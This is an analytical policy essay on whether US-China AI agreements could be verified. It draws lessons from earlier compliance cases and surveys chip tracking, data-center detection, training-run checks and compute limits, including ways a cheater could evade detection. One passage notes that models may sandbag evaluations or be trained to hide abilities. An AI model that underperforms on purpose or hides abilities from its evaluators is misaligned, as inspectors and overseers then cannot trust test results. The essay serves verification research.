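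Those 29.9 tonnes were about 0.4 percent of one year's increase in emissions, so the inspections alone would have made the problem look trivial. The air measurements showed how large it was and, a year later, that it had largely gone away. Measured levels of related chemicals also suggest that production began falling in 2017 or 2018, perhaps before the inspections started, so the crackdown may not have started the decline.

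China later gave inspectors portable detectors, offered rewards to whistleblowers and raised the penalties. It also invited the agency it had condemned to discuss enforcement. Beijing doesn't seem to have organized the cheating, since all the production sites that inspectors found were small and underground. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if companies broke it even though their government meant to comply.

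A newer problem with another gas, HFC-23, is less encouraging. Factories produce this powerful greenhouse gas as a by-product of making a refrigerant, and since 2020 an amendment to the protocol has required its parties to destroy as much of it as possible. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* estimates that the world emitted about 14,000 tonnes in 2023, five times what countries had reported for 2021. Emissions from eastern China from 2020 to 2022 were also well above reported levels. McKenna and Pike (2025) attribute 40 percent of the total to the region.

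For HFC-23, the measurements have not yet led to enforcement. A treaty official told Inside Climate News for the article *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* that countries' figures for destroyed HFC-23 are "taken at the face value" and that no cases of non-compliance are under investigation. Destroying HFC-23 costs a factory money and gives it nothing to sell, whereas foam makers who gave up CFC-11 could buy a substitute. McKenna and Pike also warned that the US government might cut its support for the monitoring network.

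### Fentanyl

Before 2019, Chinese sellers mailed fentanyl, an opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin, directly to American buyers. China had banned 25 versions of the drug one at a time, so chemists kept changing the molecule slightly to make new versions that were still legal. In December 2018, Xi promised Trump that China would control all versions of the drug as a class. The rule took effect on May 1, 2019.

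American customs officers could check the result by testing parcels, and they found that direct shipments had fallen almost to nothing. China had kept its promise. But Mexican criminal groups were already making fentanyl from precursor chemicals that Chinese companies sold them. US deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 71,000 in 2021. Many things affect that number, including the pandemic, so it doesn't measure Chinese compliance, but it does show that the ban did little to protect Americans.

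Precursors are harder to control because many have legitimate uses, and a seller can switch to a chemical that isn't yet on the list. Chinese police also had little reason of their own to make this a priority, since few people in China use fentanyl.

Beijing has treated further help as something to trade. It suspended cooperation on drugs in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed it after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. In return, the United States took a Chinese police forensic institute off its trade blacklist. In 2025, Trump imposed tariffs over fentanyl, then halved them when Xi promised tighter controls on the chemicals used to make it. American fentanyl deaths had already fallen below 50,000 in 2024. Some researchers suspect that a shortage of these chemicals contributed, but it is hard to tell how much credit Beijing deserves.

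For AI, the risk is that governments obey a rule to the letter while developers create the same danger in ways the rule doesn't cover. A limit on large training runs, for example, could lead developers to develop more efficient algorithms or to use chips in a country outside the agreement.

### Military hotlines

An agreement to answer a hotline is easy to check, because the caller knows whether anyone picked up. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials by phone. The two countries' defense ministries set up a direct line in 2008, and in 2015 they added rules for communicating in a crisis.

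On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing refused. China's defense ministry later said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Washington had also cut contact by postponing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing because of the balloon.

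Chinese officers may stay silent because they can't speak for their government until the party's leaders have decided on a position. Some Chinese strategists also argue that a reliable hotline would make American forces feel safer and so act more boldly near China's coast. If that is why calls go unanswered, the silence is a policy that better equipment won't change.

Contact between the two militaries has sometimes worked. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. In September 2024, China gave Washington some warning before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific.

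Regular talks have been just as fragile. In November 2023, the two governments held their first arms-control talks in almost five years. China suspended them the following July because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. Communication through the new AI incident channel could stop in the same way, especially if its staff have to wait for permission to speak.

### Nuclear laboratories

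In the mid-1990s, scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, began working with their Chinese counterparts. They discussed how to verify arms-control agreements and how to keep nuclear material from being lost or stolen. The laboratories had no treaty to work under, but agreed on projects within limits set by their governments. In 1998 they held a joint demonstration near Beijing of equipment for guarding and tracking nuclear material.

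The program ended amid accusations of spying. In 1999, a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen secrets about America's most advanced nuclear warheads. US intelligence agencies also concluded that espionage had probably sped up China's weapons program. But the most important suspected theft happened before the exchanges began, and scholars at Stanford criticized the Cox report for errors and unsupported claims.

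In the government's best-known case, prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos, with 59 crimes and held him in solitary confinement for about nine months. He pleaded guilty to only one charge, of mishandling information, and the judge apologized to him.

In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government called it a mistake, but most people in China didn't believe that, and the Chinese government broke off arms-control talks. Joint work between the two countries' laboratories didn't recover, but in 2015 the governments agreed to hold an annual dialogue on nuclear security.

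The exchanges ended over suspicion that one side was learning too much, even though both countries wanted to reduce the danger they dealt with. AI laboratories would be at least as exposed to such suspicion. Anthropic and OpenAI already accuse Chinese companies of copying their models, and a single arrest could end a program of joint testing.

### Has Washington kept its promises?

Chinese officials have many reasons to doubt that the United States will keep an agreement. In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia and three European countries to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was observing the limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, which also hit Chinese companies that bought Iranian oil. Iran began to exceed the limits the following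 year.

The United States had a better reason to leave the INF Treaty, a 1987 agreement with the Soviet Union that banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's inspection. But Russia later deployed a missile that the United States and its NATO allies said violated the treaty, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. The decision looked different to Beijing. American officials had complained that the treaty didn't bind China, and in 2024 the US Army sent the Philippines a launcher of a kind the treaty would have banned.

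The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama in 2016, left under Trump in 2020, rejoined under Biden in 2021 and left again under Trump in January 2026. China also objects that the United States still sells arms to Taiwan, despite saying in a 1982 joint communiqué that it intended to reduce those sales gradually. The United States maintains that this depended on China's peaceful intentions toward the island.

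According to R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a treaty can fail because a country withdraws, as Japan did from the 1922 naval treaty limiting battleships, or because it stays in and cheats secretly. In the cases above, the United States has mostly withdrawn openly, while people under China's jurisdiction have done forbidden things without announcing it. R Street thinks an AI treaty would be prone to both problems and advises the United States to talk to China without signing any agreement.

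An open withdrawal is better for the other side than a secret violation, since it at least knows what has happened. With AI, though, even the six months' notice that the INF Treaty required might not help much, because the whole American lead is roughly that long. Beijing also knows that a promise from Trump may not bind the president who takes office in January 2029. The Senate could make an agreement harder to abandon by approving it as a treaty, but that takes a two-thirds vote, and Trump left the INF Treaty even though the Senate had approved it.

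The United States has shown that it can keep a long commitment by staying in the Montreal Protocol since the beginning, under presidents of both parties. CSIS's *Moving Forward with the Obama-Xi Cybersecurity Agreement* points out that cheating has been a problem in every arms-control agreement since 1922. This is a reason to decide beforehand how much cheating an agreement can withstand, rather than to stop making agreements.

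### When agreements held

Four conditions seem to explain much of the difference between the five cases. The table describes China's side because China had to change its behavior in most of the cases.

| Case | Could outsiders check? | What could people do instead? | Did China want this anyway? | Did other disputes interfere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hacking | Partly | Hack more quietly, or for the military | Yes, Xi wanted control of his hackers | Not clearly |
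| CFC-11 | Yes, from abroad | Buy legal chemicals | Yes, for its reputation and the fund | Very little |
| Fentanyl | Yes for parcels, less for precursors | Sell precursors | Not much | Yes, Taiwan and tariffs |
| Hotlines | Yes | Stay silent | Only at times | Yes, the balloon and Taiwan |
| Nuclear laboratories | Partly | Work alone | Yes, to protect its nuclear material | Yes, spying and Belgrade |

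These cases are not a random sample, and people who already know how an agreement turned out can easily find conditions to explain it. Other cases would give a different impression. In the same 2015 fact sheet as the hacking promise, China and the United States promised to end almost all trade in ivory, and China closed its legal market at the end of 2017. In a January 2020 trade deal, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports but bought none of the extra. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines a wider range of cases, covering nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and export controls, including instances where countries broke the rules.

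Monitoring from outside made the biggest difference in the ozone case, and AI has no equivalent of air samples taken in a neighboring country, at least for models that companies keep to themselves. According to War on the Rocks, closer monitoring also carries a risk, because each additional assurance about AI may expose strategically valuable information. Fear of such exposure ended the laboratory exchanges.

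Detecting violations quickly matters as much as having access. The return of CFC-11 went publicly undetected for about five years. That delay was tolerable because the ozone layer recovers over decades, but a delay that long would defeat an agreement on frontier AI if a few months of secret training were enough to take the lead.

Alternatives to a banned activity can help or hurt an agreement. Foam makers could switch to less damaging chemicals, while fentanyl sellers switched to precursors that were just as damaging. AI companies could earn a lot from existing models, but those models can't provide whatever military or scientific advantage a more powerful one would bring.

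Neither government has yet shown a strong interest of its own in restraining AI. Beijing has been stricter about chatbot output than about catastrophic risks, and Trump has rejected a slowdown.

AI does worst on separation from other disputes because it is already linked to trade, export controls and Taiwan. The hacking agreement offers a little hope. Christopher Painter, a former State Department cyber coordinator, told Inside Cybersecurity that he didn't expect China to resume commercial hacking even if the trade conflict got worse. But his reasoning was that Beijing had other ways to retaliate, and suspending talks is usually the easiest.

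Either government can end a bilateral AI channel over an arms sale or a tariff. The Montreal Protocol was less vulnerable to such disputes because it had its own staff, money and scientists, and nearly 200 members who would notice if one of them left. An international AI body would also be harder to shut down, but Trump has ruled out global rules for AI.

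## Could each side check that the other was complying?

The better rival governments can check on each other, the stricter an agreement they can risk. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that countries might refuse to restrict their own companies unless they can see rivals doing the same. It cites the INF Treaty, a Cold War agreement that new ways of checking missiles helped make possible.

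Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement focus on chips. People can copy algorithms and data in seconds, but chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity. A United Nations (2025) brief adds that frontier models require compute and will probably need more of it.

| What to check | Who must cooperate | What the check reveals | Does it exist today? |
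|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | Chipmakers, exporters and both governments | Who owns how many chips | Partly, through customs records and company audits |
| Location and power use of data centers | Nobody for satellite images; utilities for power records | Where large sites are and roughly how big | Yes, for sites above about 10 megawatts |
| Declared training runs | The operator of the data center | What the chips are running, and perhaps code and data | Only in small pilots |
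| Results of model tests | The developer | What a model can do, and perhaps its weights or secret test questions | Yes for open-weight models, but not reliably for a rival's secret ones |

### Counting chips

Inspectors could record each AI chip as it left the factory, then follow it through testing and packaging to a known data center. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips or supply the memory and packaging those chips need. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of plants. For now, a factory that can make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret.

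Nobody keeps a complete register of this kind, and smugglers have taken advantage. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate in December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of it is detected.

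The Singapore-based company Megaspeed shows how hard it is to trace chips after a sale. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and the US Justice Department is investigating. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), some efforts to inspect shipments met obstruction.

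Comparing the exporting and importing countries' customs records is an easy way to look for missing chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though it doesn't show who was responsible. Buyers can also deceive the chip manufacturer. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an allegation that Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC.

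Chips could also help prove their location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) says that developers have demonstrated this on H100s. The *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (House Rules Committee, 2025) would accept this check, an on-site audit, or certification by an American company that controls the chips. *Tech* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Senator Banks, reported in July that the act might become part of the Senate's annual defense bill. Congress was still considering new chip controls in December. The Senate has passed a separate bill to reward people who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark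 Warner, 2026).

These measures would enforce American export controls, so Beijing has little reason to help with them. An agreement would also have to cover chips made in China, which means letting inspectors into Chinese factories. For now, leaving those chips out would create a fairly small gap. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But an agreement lasting several years would have to account for that figure rising.

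### Finding data centers

Either country can take satellite images without the other's permission, and these work well for detecting large data centers because the cooling equipment is visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100 chips need about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. A site that size usually has cooling towers or large chiller plants. Only about 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a small building with one is suspicious.

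Smaller sites are much harder to recognize. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, software for spotting data centers found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four.

Electricity records, if utilities share them, can help identify data centers, which use power at a steady rate day and night. But so do aluminum smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling.

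All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. A government could put chips inside an existing factory or disguise the cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Their estimate relies on public research, and intelligence agencies can probably find more.

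### Checking declared training runs

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are running. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed an influential method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the run. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the training and check whether the results matched the snapshots. Shavit also wanted to track chips from the factory, because the method can't catch a developer who trains on chips that inspectors don't know about.

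Later researchers added many other methods. MIRI's survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024), works through three example policies, and a 2025 version lists up to a hundred measures. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 expert interviews and organized the options into six layers:

- **Chip security features** record what a chip runs. They could give the most precise evidence, but each side would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer.
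- **Network taps** copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with what the operator declared.
- **Physical sensors** measure things like power use. Both these and some network taps could be added to existing data centers.
- **Whistleblower programs** protect and reward staff who report violations.
- **Interviews** with staff may expose inconsistent stories.
- **National intelligence** can work without the other side's consent, but an agency may be unable to show anyone else its evidence.

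Each layer, if fully built, is supposed to catch violations without the others, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues caution that people could probably get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress, while the layers that rely on staff could start sooner. It isn't clear how well the staff-based layers would work in China, where an engineer who reported a secret government project to foreigners would take an enormous risk.

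In November 2026, Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne published one of the most encouraging hardware tests so far, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). He clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained a detector on permitted work, such as answering users' requests, so that it would flag anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

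Inspectors using this method don't have to guess how a cheater will disguise training. Earlier detectors learned from examples of training, and one of them caught only 43 percent of cases when the disguise wasn't among its examples. But Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and didn't test the method against an operator who adjusts the disguise to fool the detector. An operator could also secretly train a model while inspectors were recording what permitted work looks like. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 stretches of permitted work, the detector missed one disguised run entirely and gave no sign of a problem. Inspectors would therefore need to control the chips while recording.

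Measuring the amount of computation is harder than recognizing training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, find that a power meter alone places only a weak limit on hidden work. The operator can change how much energy each operation uses, for example by changing the precision of the numbers, and a meter can't detect such choices. A cheater can therefore use less energy on the declared work and use the energy saved for undeclared work. The limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can rerun the declared work under the same conditions.

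Engineers have also started building larger systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes Amodo's pilot on a rack of H200s, which taps the network and repeats some of the computation to check it. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs racks of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures too. Both accounts come from the builders, and neither project has tested a frontier training run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips, but explicitly does not address hidden sites.

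People inside AI companies want governments to help with this work. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories signed a petition saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Altman had discussed building such tools with the White House.

### Confirming test results

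Suppose both countries agreed that no company could deploy a model that gave serious help with biological weapons. Inspectors would have to know that the developer had properly tested for this, and that the model it deployed was the one that had passed.

Inspectors can repeat tests on an open-weight model themselves, but the developer of a secret model would have to give them access. The developer won't want to hand over the weights, and the inspectors may not want to hand over their questions, which could contain sensitive information about weapons. Harack and colleagues propose a data center whose hardware and software both sides have checked. It could run the tests and release only the results. It would also help with Chinese complaints about false foreign test reports, but nobody has built one for the United States and China.

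Even a genuine test result can mislead, because a model may do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or a developer may train it to hide an ability. Baker and colleagues also point out that proving a model scored below some level doesn't prove that the test measured the danger. Governments would have to agree on what counts as a good test before they could make much use of verified scores.

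### A ban on training runs above 10^27 operations

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, two would ban training runs above 10^27 operations. That is 250 times the compute used for DeepSeek-R1. In training, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its theoretical peak. The banned run would need

10^27 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^12 chip-seconds,

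or about 29 million chip-days. With 100,000 chips it would take about 290 days, and a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years.

Newer chips shorten these times. Epoch AI's data on chip smuggling imply that Nvidia's B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, or about 10^15 useful operations a second if developers use it as efficiently as the H100. The table also shows the times if training becomes ten times more efficient, so that a developer needs only 10^26 operations to produce the same model.

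| Chips at the site | H100, today's methods | H100, ten times more efficient | B200, today's methods | B200, ten times more efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 290 days | 29 days | 116 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 8 years | 290 days | 3 years | 116 days |
| 1,000 | 79 years | 8 years | 32 years | 3 years |

With today's methods, the ban looks fairly easy to police. To finish in a year, a cheater would need about 32,000 B200s, or about 79,000 H100s drawing around 80 megawatts. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding a site that large unless the cheater took great care to hide it.

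If algorithms became ten times more efficient, a company could train the dangerous model with 10^26 operations, which the original ban would allow. The governments would have to lower the limit to 10^26. A cheater could then train the model in a year with about 7,900 H100s or 3,200 B200s, at a site small enough for satellites to miss. Inspectors can mostly enforce the original ban from outside, but enforcing the lower limit could depend on counting chips and on informants.

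On its own, MIRI's proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 operations would be much harder to verify, because a cheater could break it within a year using about 80 H100s, which would fit in a shipping container. The proposal therefore allows no more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, since 16 would take about five years to reach the limit. It would also ban research into more efficient training, which would delay the point at which 16 chips became too many to leave unmonitored.

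A cheater could also divide a training run among several sites. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency, so they think inspectors will have to check small data centers as well as large ones. If they are right, eight hidden sites with 10,000 H100s each could break the 10^27 limit in about a year.

### Chips missing from the count

Smuggled chips could make a hidden run much faster. A single network of 660,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^27 operations in about 44 days. Many different buyers own the smuggled chips, and a government that tried to gather most of them would attract attention. But about 12 percent of them would be enough to break the limit in a year.

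Beijing may know about chips that are missing from American records. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal within China, so owners have no obvious reason to hide them from their own government. If Beijing wanted an agreement to work, it could order companies to declare their chips and promise not to punish them. Washington would have to make a similar promise, since a company that admitted to owning smuggled chips might otherwise face American sanctions. Verification would be harder if the Chinese government wanted to cheat and declared only some of the chips it knew about.

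American inspectors could compare China's declaration with factory records and their own intelligence, but a margin of error would remain. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for worldwide. Both governments would have to decide whether they could accept that uncertainty. It would matter less if the limit were far below the level they considered dangerous, because a cheater who slightly exceeded it would still be far from causing a catastrophe.

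### Secrets and joint research

Inspections can expose what each side most wants to protect. An inspector at a data center may learn how its security works, and a device that reads the traffic between chips could leak a model's weights. Verification could also help a government gain power over its own companies and citizens, a danger that Baker and colleagues take seriously.

Supporters reply that inspectors don't need to see everything. Bucknall and colleagues compare AI verification with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified cameras of limited resolution. Similarly, an inspector could be told only whether a training run stayed below the limit, while the code and data remained inside the building. This protects secrets only if both sides trust the device that gives the answer, and each will suspect the other of putting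 a back door in it.

One solution is to develop the devices together and publish the designs, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of safety research to see where working with a rival would carry the least risk:

| Area | Risk of helping the rival |
|---|---|
| Verification methods | Low if researchers work on confirming things both sides already know, such as the compute used in a run; higher if they need details of sensitive hardware |
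| Shared protocols | Low, because the work mostly writes down existing knowledge, though governments may push for standards that favor their own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | Higher, because the same computers and software can make AI more capable, and a partner could tamper with them |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Higher, especially for weapons, because good tests contain sensitive knowledge |

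They don't rule out joint work in any of the four areas. One protocol they suggest is a shared definition of an AI incident, which Washington and Beijing need anyway for their new incident channel. The United States has also given a rival safety technology before. In the early 1960s, it shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, which may not be true of some AI safety methods.

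### Models that are already public

Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so developers would have to let someone test it beforehand, while it was still secret.

Limits on new training also do little about models that people already have, because changing an existing model takes far less compute than building one. MIRI's proposal sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for this additional training, which 100 H100s could reach in about a month. Inspectors are very unlikely to find every such group of chips from outside. An agreement could stop future open-weight models from becoming more dangerous, but the two countries would still have to defend themselves against people misusing the current ones.

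### What could be checked now?

Similar domestic rules, exchanges of testing methods and a channel for communicating about incidents need little checking, because a country loses little if the other side does not do its part.

Countries could verify some more ambitious agreements with existing methods. Harack and colleagues think they could already verify joint projects and, if they accept some risk of misuse, transfers of chips or knowledge. For Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory, each country would also have to check that the other wasn't secretly running a better one. Countries could probably use satellites to verify a limit on building very large new data centers. A complete shutdown of known chips would be easier to check than a limit on how companies use them, because inspectors could confirm that the power was off. But a shutdown would require far more from both countries and wouldn't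 affect hidden sites.

Governments would need new technology to check compliance with a ban on large training runs that still allowed the same chips to do other work, and to test a rival's secret models reliably. Harack and colleagues think governments could verify rules for data centers after about five years of serious effort. The small pilots of 2026 are a start. Whether five years is soon enough depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

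Limits on military AI are the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues rate the possibility of verifying rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of work, because armies won't let a rival examine the software in their drones. If Trump and Xi did agree in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in major military operations, neither can yet confirm that the other is doing so.
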